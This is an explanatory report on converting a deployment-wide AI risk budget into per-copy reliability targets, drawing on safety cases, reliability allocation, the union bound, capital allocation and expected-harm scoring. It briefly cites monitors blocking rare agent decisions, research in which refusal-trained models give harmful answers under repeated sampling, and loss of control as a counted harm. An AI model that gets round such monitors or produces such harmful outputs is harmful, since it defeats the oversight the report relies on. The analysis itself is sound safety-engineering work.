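# From a Risk Budget for a Whole AI Deployment to a Reliability Target for Each Copy

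## What a risk budget is and where its number comes from

A risk budget is the largest probability of a specified harm that someone will accept from an activity over a stated period. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used such limits for decades. They are newer in AI, and applying them is complicated because a developer usually runs thousands of copies of the same model at once. The public bears the combined risk of all the copies, but a test usually examines one copy at a time. Someone therefore has to work out how reliable each copy must be for the whole deployment to stay within its budget, and the answer can change by several orders of magnitude depending on the assumptions.

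This report uses one example throughout. A developer runs 10,000 copies of one model for 90 days. Each copy completes 100 tasks a day, so together they complete a million a day and 90 million over the period. The developer will accept a 0.1% probability of serious harm from all of this activity combined.

Real deployments are already larger than the one in the example. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that around 30,000 AI agents were at work at any given time on its most-used internal platform, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a job in many steps, using software tools.) That is three times the number in the example, and it doesn't include the copies that serve customers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and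 that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or roughly 700 a day. A blocked decision is not a catastrophe and may have been harmless, but very rare events happen every day at this volume, which is why this subject exists.

### Copies, failures and harm

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text and data it is processing). All the copies share the same weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. The deployment includes the copies, the software around them, the people who supervise them and the procedures those people follow. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this whole a "macrosystem". Their example is OpenAI's millions of running instances of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the protocols for changing the scope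 of the deployment.

The deployment window is the period over which the developer counts the risk, 90 days in the example. Permission to deploy expires when the window ends, and the developer has to make the safety argument again. Clymer and colleagues compare this to the certificates that operators in other industries must renew.

Much of what follows depends on distinguishing failure from harm. A failure is an action by a copy that could cause the harm in question, and the harm is the actual damage. A copy that sends a destructive command to a hospital's server has failed, but patients may be unharmed if a monitor blocks the command or the hospital has a backup. The risk budget limits harm from the deployment as a whole, while a per-copy target is the largest probability of failure that one copy may have over the window. An engineer can restate that target per task or per hour.

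A risk budget also depends on which harms are attributed to the AI systems. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe against the deployment if it would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement, whether a human misused them or they acted on their own. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider a simpler legal test, which counts any harm that would not have occurred but for the model. They find it too broad in practice, since a general-purpose technology contributes a little to a huge number of events. One possible rule they suggest is to count only first-order effects, which would include an attack that a criminal carries out with the model's help but not the hardship of a worker whom the model displaces.

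### Why "99.9% safe" means nothing by itself

Suppose the developer in the example announces that its model is 99.9% safe. If the remaining 0.1% is the chance of failure on each task, 90 million tasks should produce 90,000 failures. If it is the chance that a given copy fails at some point in the 90 days, ten of the 10,000 copies should fail. If it is the chance that the whole deployment causes some named disaster, 999 in 1,000 such 90-day periods should pass without one. Depending on which chance the developer means, the product could be one that nobody should ship or one that some people would consider acceptable.

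A usable risk budget specifies a harm, a time window and a probability. If any of these is missing, the budget could allow almost any level of risk.

A given probability is a stricter limit when the budget covers more kinds of harm. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with American rocket launches. The regulator used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The permitted total rose only slightly, from about 90 in a million, but someone comparing 30 with 100 might think the rules had become three times looser. Similarly, an AI developer that allows a 0.1% risk each for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over its systems has accepted a total risk close to 0.3%.

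The window has a similar effect. If the developer renews a 0.1% budget every 90 days and uses all of it each time, the risk adds up to about 0.4% a year and 4% over a decade. Units can be even more misleading. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that hourly rate, 10,000 copies running around the clock for 90 days would accumulate 21.6 million hours and a total risk of about 2%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% budget, even though one in a billion sounds much stricter than one in a thousand.

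A window can also end before the harm occurs. Koessler and colleagues consider twelve months as a natural period for a company, then point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If a copy gives decisive help in week three and the attack comes two years later, a budget limited to damage within the window would leave out the attack. It would be more sensible to count the harm in the window when the failure occurred, though the developer would then not know the total harm for a window when it ended.

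For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that the AI causes. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The right baseline is less clear. If it includes the models that competitors are about to release, each company can use its competitors' recklessness to excuse its own.

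### Where 0.1% comes from

The figure in the running example comes from Clymer and colleagues, who offer it only as an illustration. They define a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Their definition requires the probability of catastrophe over the deployment window to be below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%". They define catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, for which they suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

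A budget of 0.1% per 90 days for a disaster that kills 1,000 people looks lax beside the limits that regulators have set for older hazards. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents of that size. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK Health and Safety Commission treats a probability of one in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office sets the corresponding limits at one in a billion and one in 100 billion. The budget amounts to about 0.4% a year, which is forty times the level that the UK commission rejects and even further above the Swiss limits. The comparison is rough because the activities differ in extent and in their value to society, and Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify a looser limit.

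Koessler and colleagues find that those regulators chose their numbers in three ways. Some looked at the risks that people already take, for instance by driving. Most appear to have copied a figure from another industry or jurisdiction. A few, mainly in shipping, tried to weigh costs and benefits systematically, but they too borrowed a ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, with company revenues as the measure of benefit. This last method transfers poorly to AI because a scientific advance may be worth a great deal to the world without adding to anyone's revenue.

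Many industries set two limits on risk instead of one. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and risk below the lower limit requires no further action. Between the two, the operator must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. British nuclear regulators set the upper limit for the risk of a member of the public dying at one in 10,000 per plant-year and the lower limit at one in a million. An AI developer could adopt the same structure, with 0.1% as the upper limit and an obligation to keep reducing risk below it.

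Another weakness of a single figure is that it doesn't distinguish between catastrophes of different severity. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probabilities for more severe outcomes, following the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk matrix. The matrix is a grid of 25 boxes, with five rows for likelihood, from "frequent" to "extremely improbable", and five columns for severity, from "catastrophic" to "negligible". An assessor finds the box for each hazard and checks whether it falls in the unacceptable region. To stay outside that region, a more severe hazard must have a lower probability. (Some regulators draw the same principle as a curve of deaths against frequency.) For AI, Clymer and colleagues imagine a scale from "10 - 100 lives lost" up to "total human disempowerment". A developer who followed them would have a separate budget for each band of severity, and 0.1%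 could be at most one of those budgets.

Legislators have meanwhile begun to define the harm. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the study took its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from certain frontier AI laws. This is a usable description of harm, and its bar is much lower than thousands of deaths. A developer who switched to it from thousands of deaths and kept the same 0.1% would be making a stricter promise, because more events would count against it. The definition also covers a software failure that destroys more than a billion dollars without injuring anyone, and it is not obvious that such a failure belongs under the same probability as 50 deaths. A risk budget based on this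 definition would still need a time window and a probability.

### What companies have committed to

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then used capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at assisting with biological weapons or at hacking, beyond which the company must add protections before continuing. A year later, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that the industry had largely focused on capability thresholds, but that risk thresholds were "steadily gaining traction" in reports on AI safety and governance. One more recent example is the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling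 Policy, which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's progress rather than the probability of harm. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU AI Act, also lets each company choose its own number. Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each company that signs to describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk. The company must also define tiers of risk and the protections each tier would need. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities, and set in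 advance so that a company cannot relax its standards when a release is near.

Newman and colleagues object to this. They argue that makers of food and medicines are not the sole judges of whether their products are safe, and that the people who bear the risk of AI should have a say in its limits through government, universities and civil society. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, but they encourage companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

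One good reason to prefer capabilities to probabilities is that capabilities are easier to test. Evaluators can check whether a model solves a hacking exercise, but nobody can test directly whether a deployment has a 0.1% chance of killing thousands of people, and Koessler and colleagues regard current estimates of such risks as highly unreliable. A numerical limit also gives a company a motive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy to do. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and for now letting both inform decisions without dictating them.

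Even with better testing, though, an engineer could not use a capability threshold to work out how rarely each copy must fail, because a model's capabilities are the same whether the developer runs ten copies or 10,000. That calculation requires a limit on the risk of the whole deployment, however uncertain the estimate behind it.

### From the total to one copy

A risk budget that specifies a harm, a time window and a probability still does not determine a per-copy target, because the target also depends on how failures cause harm. A single-failure harm can result from the failure of any one copy, as when a copy gives a terrorist the missing step for a weapon. A joint-failure harm requires many copies to fail in the same period, as when the copies that write a bank's software and the copies that check it all miss the same flaw. Preventing a single-failure harm therefore depends on the reliability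 of every copy, whereas a budget for a joint-failure harm can tolerate some individual failures if they do not coincide. People also disagree about how to weigh the possible outcomes. A developer who adds up expected harm (the probability of each outcome times its severity) may reach a different target from one who plans for the worst case.

Failures are independent if one copy's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail. But copies of one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so a single misleading message might make thousands of them fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A reliability target that ignores it can be too strict for one kind of harm and far too lenient for another.

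The definition of a risk budget doesn't determine whether the budget should increase as the deployment grows. If the developer goes from 10,000 copies to 20,000, it can keep the total risk at 0.1% and require each copy to be more reliable, or it can let the total rise, arguing that twice as many copies do twice as much good.

The developer must also decide whether its safety case covers one copy, the model version that all copies share, or the whole deployment, including its monitors and human supervisors. If a monitor catches most failures before they do damage, a copy that would be unacceptable alone may be acceptable inside the deployment. The developer can then loosen the copy's reliability target to the extent that it can show the monitor works.

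## The case for dividing the budget among the copies

The most direct way to turn a total into a target for one copy is to divide it, and the practical argument for doing so is strong. Nobody builds or tests a whole deployment at once. One team trains the model, another writes its instructions, and a third decides which tools a copy may use. If all they know is that the total risk must stay below 0.1%, they can't tell whether a failure rate of one in a million per copy is good enough. (With 10,000 copies, it is ten times too high.)

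Reliability engineers call this division "allocation" or "apportionment". *Reliability and Six Sigma*, a textbook excerpted by GlobalSpec, calls it essential when different design teams or subcontractors build the parts of a system. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, also excerpted by GlobalSpec, explains that designers can choose materials and configurations once they know how much unreliability each part may have. It adds that a target for every screw is usually impractical, so the division should stop at the major components for which a designer is responsible. In an AI deployment, a single copy is a sensible place to stop, because evaluators usually test single copies.

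Limits on individual agents can fail badly if they aren't derived from the total budget. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a company with 50 AI purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a cap on how often it ordered, and the company would tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. When a price alert prompted the agents to buy at the same time, every order passed its own check, but total exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance and exceeded it in all 300 runs. Under the same individual limits, exposure stayed within the tolerance with ten agents but reached 48 times the tolerance with 1,000. These multiples depend on the simulation's parameters, but any fixed limit per agent will eventually allow agents to exceed a fixed total as their number grows.

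Mohammadi's remedy was a shared ledger instead of equal shares. Software charged each order to a common balance before the order went through, and rejected any that would overdraw it. An equal split would have wasted more of the budget. It would have given each of the 50 agents $5,000 a day, while the ledger charged about $7,800 for a typical $15,000 order, so most agents could not have made even one typical purchase. But a ledger works only if software can price each order in advance. A developer cannot track how much of its allowed risk of catastrophe a copy has used, so the developer has to set a limit beforehand and look for evidence that the copy meets it.

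### Deriving the rule

Suppose that N copies fail independently, each with probability p over the deployment window, and that any one failure causes the harm. A given copy gets through the window without failing with probability 1 - p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all N copies get through with probability (1 - p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 - (1 - p)^N

Setting the chance of at least one failure, 1 - (1 - p)^N, equal to the budget B and solving for p gives p = 1 - (1 - B)^(1/N). For a small budget, the terms after 1 - Np in the expansion of (1 - p)^N are negligible, so the chance of at least one failure is roughly Np. Setting Np equal to B gives each copy a target of about B/N.

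Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* gives the exact rule in terms of success rather than failure. If a system works only when all n of its subsystems work, and the engineer knows nothing else about them, each subsystem's required reliability is the nth root of the system's.

In the running example, B/N is 0.1% divided by 10,000, or 1 in 10 million per copy. The exact formula gives 1.0005 in 10 million, so the shortcut is slightly stricter, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. Each copy completes 9,000 tasks in 90 days, so the target is about 1.1 in 100 billion per task, or about 4.6 in 100 billion per hour of running time.

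Reliability Analytics lists four remedies for a design that falls short of its reliability target: better components, fewer components, running components below their rated load, and redundancy. The equivalents for an AI developer would be a better model, fewer copies, easier tasks, and a second copy that checks the first. The second copy adds less protection if it has the same weights as the first and therefore the same blind spots.

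The shortcut is inaccurate when Np is large. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output each time. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful output per day as Np, which equals 1. That is the average number of harmful outputs per day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none. The deployment in the running example also handles a million tasks a day, so this failure rate would be far too high for it.

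An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how quickly small probabilities build up. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A developer who had seen only one answer per request would have badly underestimated what 10,000 copies might do, although these are small models and a harmful answer is far from a catastrophe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly note that a model can respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

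Clymer and colleagues also give the formula 1 - (1 - p)^N, but reject it as "naive", partly because a developer who saw one failed attempt at a catastrophe would tighten controls before the next. Another weakness is that the formula assumes the copies fail independently.

### When failures are not independent

Copies with the same weights probably don't fail independently, but B/N is still a safe target for single-failure harms, however the copies' failures are related.

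If there are 10 billion equally likely outcomes for the 90 days, a copy with a failure probability of 1 in 10 million fails in 1,000 of them. Adding these up across all 10,000 copies gives 10 million. If no two copies fail in the same outcome, 10 million of the 10 billion outcomes contain a failure, which is 0.1%. If some copies fail in the same outcome, fewer outcomes contain a failure, so the share can never exceed 0.1%.

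In general, the probability that at least one copy fails is at most the sum of the copies' individual probabilities, or Np if each of the N copies fails with probability p. This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound. It also applies to the tasks within one copy, so the target of 1.1 in 100 billion per task is still safe even if a copy's mistakes come in clusters. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) uses the inequality to plan routes for aircraft and spacecraft, dividing a limit on the chance of any collision into a limit for each obstacle and moment. Control engineers still use this method, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

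How much of the budget the rule wastes depends on how the failures overlap:

- If no two copies ever fail in the same window, the chance of any failure is exactly Np. A target looser than B/N would break the budget.
- If the copies fail independently, overlaps are so rare that B/N is almost exactly right. At that target, the total risk in the running example is 0.09995%.
- If all the copies always fail together, the chance of any failure is simply p. Each copy could then have a failure probability of 0.1%, which is 10,000 times looser than B/N.

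Positive correlation between copies therefore makes at least one failure less likely for a given p. The average number of failures per window is Np in all three cases, but correlation concentrates the failures in fewer windows. Windows with failures are therefore rarer and contain more failures on average.

Ono and colleagues think that most practical problems are closer to the case without overlaps, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle usually doesn't hit another at the same time. This reasoning doesn't apply well to copies of one model, which can all receive the same misleading message. When overlaps are common, the rule can be stricter than necessary. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020), which concerns limits on electricity grids, describes equal division as typically too conservative, particularly when some limits are perfectly correlated.

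A developer might therefore want to loosen the target because it expects failures to be correlated, but a mistake could put it far over its budget. Suppose it assumed that all copies fail together, allowed each a failure probability of 0.1%, and then found that the failures were independent. It should expect ten failures per window, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99%. If it used B/N and the copies did fail together, it would have made each copy more reliable than necessary but stayed within its budget.

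The guarantee holds only if p includes failures from shared causes. In another of Mohammadi's simulations, the ledger's charges were based on the company recovering about 75% of an order's value if it went wrong, but a shared shock cut this to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger's recorded balance was within its limit. The same error can affect B/N. If evaluators test copies only under ordinary conditions and miss the message that would make them misbehave, their estimate of p will be too low, and so will the sum.

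### Unequal shares

The union bound requires only that the shares add up to no more than B, and there is little mathematical reason to make them equal. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers an agent that works through a series of steps, each with a limit on its chance of failure given that the earlier steps succeeded. It proves that equal limits give the highest guaranteed chance of completing the whole series. With a total budget of 0.1%, however, the advantage over even the most lopsided split is less than one in two million. According to the same paper, giving more of the budget to a much harder step could work better in practice.

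Ono and colleagues use the example of a racing driver to explain the benefit of unequal shares. The driver must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall at a corner shortens the route, but doing so on a straight gains nothing. A good driver therefore leaves a wide margin on the straights and takes nearly all the permitted risk at the corner. By the same logic, a developer should give a larger share of the risk budget to the copies whose useful work would fall most if they had to be more reliable.

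The budget can also be divided by exposure. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 copies are office assistants that each handle 50 tasks a day, while the other 1,000 manage live servers and each handle 550. Together they still complete a million tasks a day. An equal limit per task gives each server copy eleven times an office copy's share of the budget.

The developer may also account for what each copy can access. Suppose every failure by a server copy causes serious harm, but only one in 100 failures by an office copy does, because office copies can only draft documents. An office copy could then fail 100 times as often for the same risk of harm. The table shows the highest failure probability allowed for each copy over 90 days under the three rules, all of which keep the total risk of harm within 0.1%.

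| Basis for the division | Each office copy | Each server copy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per copy | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Equal share per task | 0.5 in 10 million | 5.5 in 10 million |
| Equal share per task, adjusted for access | 50 in 10 million | 5.5 in 10 million |

Exposure alone gives the server copies a looser target than the office copies, but adjusting for access reverses the order. A developer who adopted the last row would need good evidence for the one-in-100 figure, since it would no longer hold if an office copy found a way to reach the servers.

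### Charging each part for its marginal risk

Banks hold capital against losses, and they face a similar problem when they divide it among their business units. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) details one solution, called Euler allocation. The bank works out how fast its total risk would rise if a unit grew slightly, then multiplies this rate by the unit's size to get the unit's capital charge.

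Suppose tests put the chance of causing serious harm at 0.2 in 10 million for each office copy and 12 in 10 million for each server copy. Each copy adds almost exactly its own probability to the total risk, so the 9,000 office copies contribute 0.018% and the 1,000 server copies contribute 0.12%. The total of 0.138% exceeds the 0.1% budget, and the server copies account for 87% of it although they are only a tenth of the deployment. Withdrawing 317 server copies would bring the total within budget, whereas withdrawing every office copy would still leave it at 0.12%.

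Tasche proves that if a unit earns more relative to its Euler charge than the bank earns relative to its total risk, expanding the unit slightly always improves the bank's ratio of return to risk. No other charges have this property. A developer could use the charges in the same way to decide which kinds of copy to add. Another method charges each unit the difference between the total risk with and without it. Tasche shows that for risk measures that reward diversification, these charges generally add up to less than the total, so part of the risk is not assigned to any unit.

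Euler charges add up to the total risk only if the risk measure scales in proportion, so that doubling every unit doubles the risk. *Capital allocation and tail central moments* (2026) examines a measure based on powers of the losses, which meets this condition only if one takes the corresponding root. The expected number of harmful failures meets it, but the chance of at least one failure does not, because doubling the number of copies less than doubles that chance. For independent copies, the difference is trivial when the total risk is 0.1%, but when the total risk is 63%, the charges add up to only 37%. If all copies always fail together, adding or removing one leaves the chance of failure unchanged, so every copy's charge is zero even if the total risk is large.

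The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an undated web page, recommends Euler allocation for AI, though it acknowledges that the approach had notable failures in the 2008 financial crisis. Tasche also reports a criticism that Euler allocation doesn't suit large institutions whose units manage their own risk. A likely reason is that one unit's charge can change when another unit changes its business. This would be awkward for a developer too, since the budget is divided to give each team a number it can work to on its own.

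### An additive budget for components

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose an additive risk budget for AI systems that they divide among components instead of copies. CENTRY is a design for a monitor that watches an AI system's inputs and actions, estimates which component is raising the risk, and restricts the system's use of that component. The total budget is the sum of three shares:

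B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M)

Datasets, hardware and models each get a share of the budget. Each must stay within its own share, so a safe dataset can't make up for a risky model. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm.

Adding the three risks together assumes that each part of the expected harm can be assigned to a single component, which is often impossible. A few false records in a dataset might do no damage until there is a model capable of acting on them, and it is not clear how much of the resulting harm belongs to the data and how much to the model. Banerjee and Raju call the sum an "operational decomposition" and do not claim that the components are causally independent. The shares include the effects of any interactions, in proportions that depend on how the developer calibrates the ratings.

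This makes CENTRY's sum a weaker guarantee than the union bound. Adding the copies' failure probabilities can overstate the total risk when failures overlap, but it can't understate it. CENTRY's sum is an approximation that could be too high or too low, so three components within their shares don't by themselves prove that the whole system is within budget. The monitor also has to infer each component's risk from the system's behaviour, because nobody can observe that risk directly.

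CENTRY's division doesn't produce a per-copy target either. All 10,000 copies in the running example use the same model and would draw on the same share, B(M). A developer that gave the model half of its 0.1% budget would still have to divide that half by 10,000, leaving each copy a target of 0.5 in 10 million for failures that originate in the model.

### Counting failures without weighing them

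The main objection to B/N is that it treats all failures as equally bad. A 0.1% chance that one copy causes a fatal accident uses up the whole budget, and so does a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 copies fail together and cause thousands of accidents. Few people would find these two risks equally acceptable.

Mohammadi makes the same objection to counting purchases. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract are each one action, but the company's losses if something goes wrong are very different. Limiting the number of actions is unsafe if the limit is based on all of them being mild, but basing it on all of them being severe leaves the agents almost nothing to do. In a simulation with both refundable and final transactions, counting each type by its likely loss allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value.

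Defenders of dividing the budget can reply that a developer can set a separate budget for each band of severity, following Clymer and colleagues. Suppose the developer allows a 0.1% chance of an event that kills at least 50 people and a 0.001% chance of one that kills at least 10,000. If a single copy could cause either event, its target is 1 in 10 million for the first and 1 in a billion for the second. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for harms that have no common unit, such as leaked data, service outages and damage to reputation.

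A developer can also adapt the rule to harms that require several copies to fail in the same window. If a harm requires at least k failures, its probability is at most Np/k, however the failures are related. (The average number of failures per window is Np, and if windows with k or more failures were more common than Np/k, they alone would push the average above Np.) The target for each copy is then kB/N. If killing 10,000 people would require half of the copies to fail together, a budget of 0.001% allows each copy a failure probability of 5 in a million, which is 5,000 times the target for a harm that one copy could cause alone.

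Separate budgets address much of the objection, but they create sharp boundaries. An event that kills 9,999 people would count only against the 0.1% budget, but with one more death it would be subject to a limit 100 times stricter. An event that kills 49 would not count at all. The developer could make the jumps between limits smaller by adding more severity bands, but it would have to justify a limit for each band and find evidence that the copies meet it.

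## The case for judging by expected harm

A developer can avoid sharp boundaries between bands of severity by judging a deployment on its expected harm, the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity. On this view, a deployment is acceptable if its benefits exceed its expected harm and no better option is available. A fixed figure such as 0.1% has no special status.

The main argument for this view is that, over many such decisions, always choosing the option with the highest expected net benefit will almost certainly produce a better total outcome than any other rule, provided that no single loss is large enough to outweigh the rest. The view also fits ordinary practice. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a guide for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) accept that an organisation may tolerate a higher failure rate where the potential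 harm is minor.

### Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer is a "triplet" of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. The table applies this definition to the running example with three invented scenarios, assuming that at most one happens in a window.

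| Scenario | Probability over 90 days | Damage | Expected harm | Chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy deletes a customer's database | 20% | $1 million | $200,000 | 20.51% |
| A faulty instruction leads copies to corrupt many customers' records | 0.5% | $40 million | $200,000 | 0.51% |
| A copy helps an attacker shut down a power grid | 0.01% | $2 billion | $200,000 | 0.01% |

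Kaplan and Garrick plot the last column against the damage and call the result a risk curve. They also add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, and estimate its probability from the fact that none has occurred.

Many engineers define risk more simply, as an event's probability multiplied by its consequences. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* describes this as common practice, with the result often given in euros per year. For the deployment in the table, this method gives a total of $600,000 per window, or $60 per copy.

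Kaplan and Garrick call this definition "misleading". They say risk is probability *and* consequence, because multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. All three rows of the table have the same expected harm, but the developer could pay for a deleted database out of revenue, while an attack on a power grid might bankrupt it. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce the curve to one number by assigning a value to each level of damage, but warn that this loses a lot of information. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) still insisted that risk "is not a number".

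Their paper supports the other half of the expected-harm view, that one must weigh risk against benefit, much more strongly. They argue that no risk is acceptable when considered in isolation, since a rational person would take one only in return for something. Even a risk that brings large benefits is unacceptable if the same benefits are available more safely, or if a small expense would reduce the risk. By this standard, a developer can't settle on 0.1% without asking what the deployment is for and what the alternatives are.

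### A safety score for AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the product of probability and severity to score AI agents. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of which simulates an airline's customer service. A second language model checked each attempt for violations such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. It rated each violation as low, medium or high severity, which counted as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task with several violations took the rating of the worst. The score is:

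Safety = 1 - (probability of a violation) × (average severity when there is one)

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks. Over the 90 million tasks in the running example, the second agent would commit 900,000 high-severity violations. The worst violation also counts only four times as much as the mildest on this scale, whereas the damage in the table above varies by a factor of 2,000. The score is useful for comparing agents, but a developer couldn't use it to estimate expected harm in dollars or lives.

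Rabanser and colleagues credit this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, although those two had warned against multiplying probability by consequence. Rabanser and colleagues share that concern. Their overall reliability score averages an agent's consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety, because they consider safety violations a "tail phenomenon", in which the rare extreme cases matter most. An average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They report safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, so an agent can't make up for worse safety with better consistency.

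### Expected failures add up

Expected harm is easier to calculate than the chance of at least one failure, because calculating the average number of failures doesn't require knowing how the copies' failures are related.

To see why, imagine a spreadsheet with a row for each of a million equally likely ways the 90 days could go, and a column for each copy. A cell contains 1 if that copy fails and 0 if it doesn't. If each copy fails with probability p, each column contains p million ones, so all N columns together contain Np million. Dividing by the million rows gives an average of Np failures per row. Moving the ones up or down within their columns changes which copies fail together, but not the total.

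If each of 10,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing in a given window, the average is 100 failures per window. If the copies fail independently, about 95% of windows will have between 80 and 120 failures. If they always fail together, an average of 99 windows in 100 will have no failures and one will have 10,000.

If every failure causes harm L, the expected harm is NpL. If harms and probabilities differ between copies, it is the sum of each copy's probability of failure times the harm that failure would cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, splits the harm into severity and "blast radius", or how much a harmful action can reach. The paper adapts this from the formula banks use for loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the amount outstanding and the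 share of it the bank would lose. Blast radius is often the easiest part for a developer to change, because restricting a copy's access doesn't require retraining the model.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply a similar calculation to AI misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They add up the results and subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. This lets them compare safety policies that different companies wrote in incompatible terms. But they describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, find the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number, and say the calculation does not determine whether to release a model. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), one advantage of such estimates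 is that events can disprove a numerical forecast more easily than a claim that a model "significantly" increases risk.

### A cost-benefit test for one copy

Suppose each copy produces a benefit of v per window, after running costs but before any losses from failures. The deployment's expected net benefit is then:

Nv - NpL = N(v - pL)

This is positive when pL is less than v, whatever the number of copies. A second copy doubles both the expected benefit and the expected harm, so if one copy is worth running, 10,000 are too, and adding copies doesn't by itself require each one to be more reliable.

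If a failure costs $1 million and each copy produces $10,000 of benefit over the 90 days, a copy is worth running as long as its failure probability over that period is below 1%, or about 1.1 in a million per task. Dividing the 0.1% budget by 10,000 copies gave a target of 1 in 10 million per copy, which is 100,000 times stricter than the 1% threshold.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar rule for choosing between an agent and a chatbot that leaves more of the work to the user. An agent that saves time can be less reliable than the chatbot and still be worth choosing, as long as the difference in reliability is no more than the value of the time saved divided by the expected cost of a failure. The number of agents doesn't appear in this rule either.

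At the 1% limit, the deployment in the example only breaks even, because it produces $100 million of benefit and, on average, 100 failures that together cost $100 million. A developer who took Kaplan and Garrick's advice would keep improving the model until the next improvement cost more than the harm it prevented. That calculation depends heavily on the number of copies. Suppose a $1 million change to the training process would lower the failure probability from 1% to 0.9%. With 10,000 copies, the change would prevent ten failures and save $10 million per window. With 100 copies, it would save only $100,000. A larger deployment should therefore often be safer per copy on this view too, because the developer can spread the cost of an improvement over more copies.

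### Why the two targets differ

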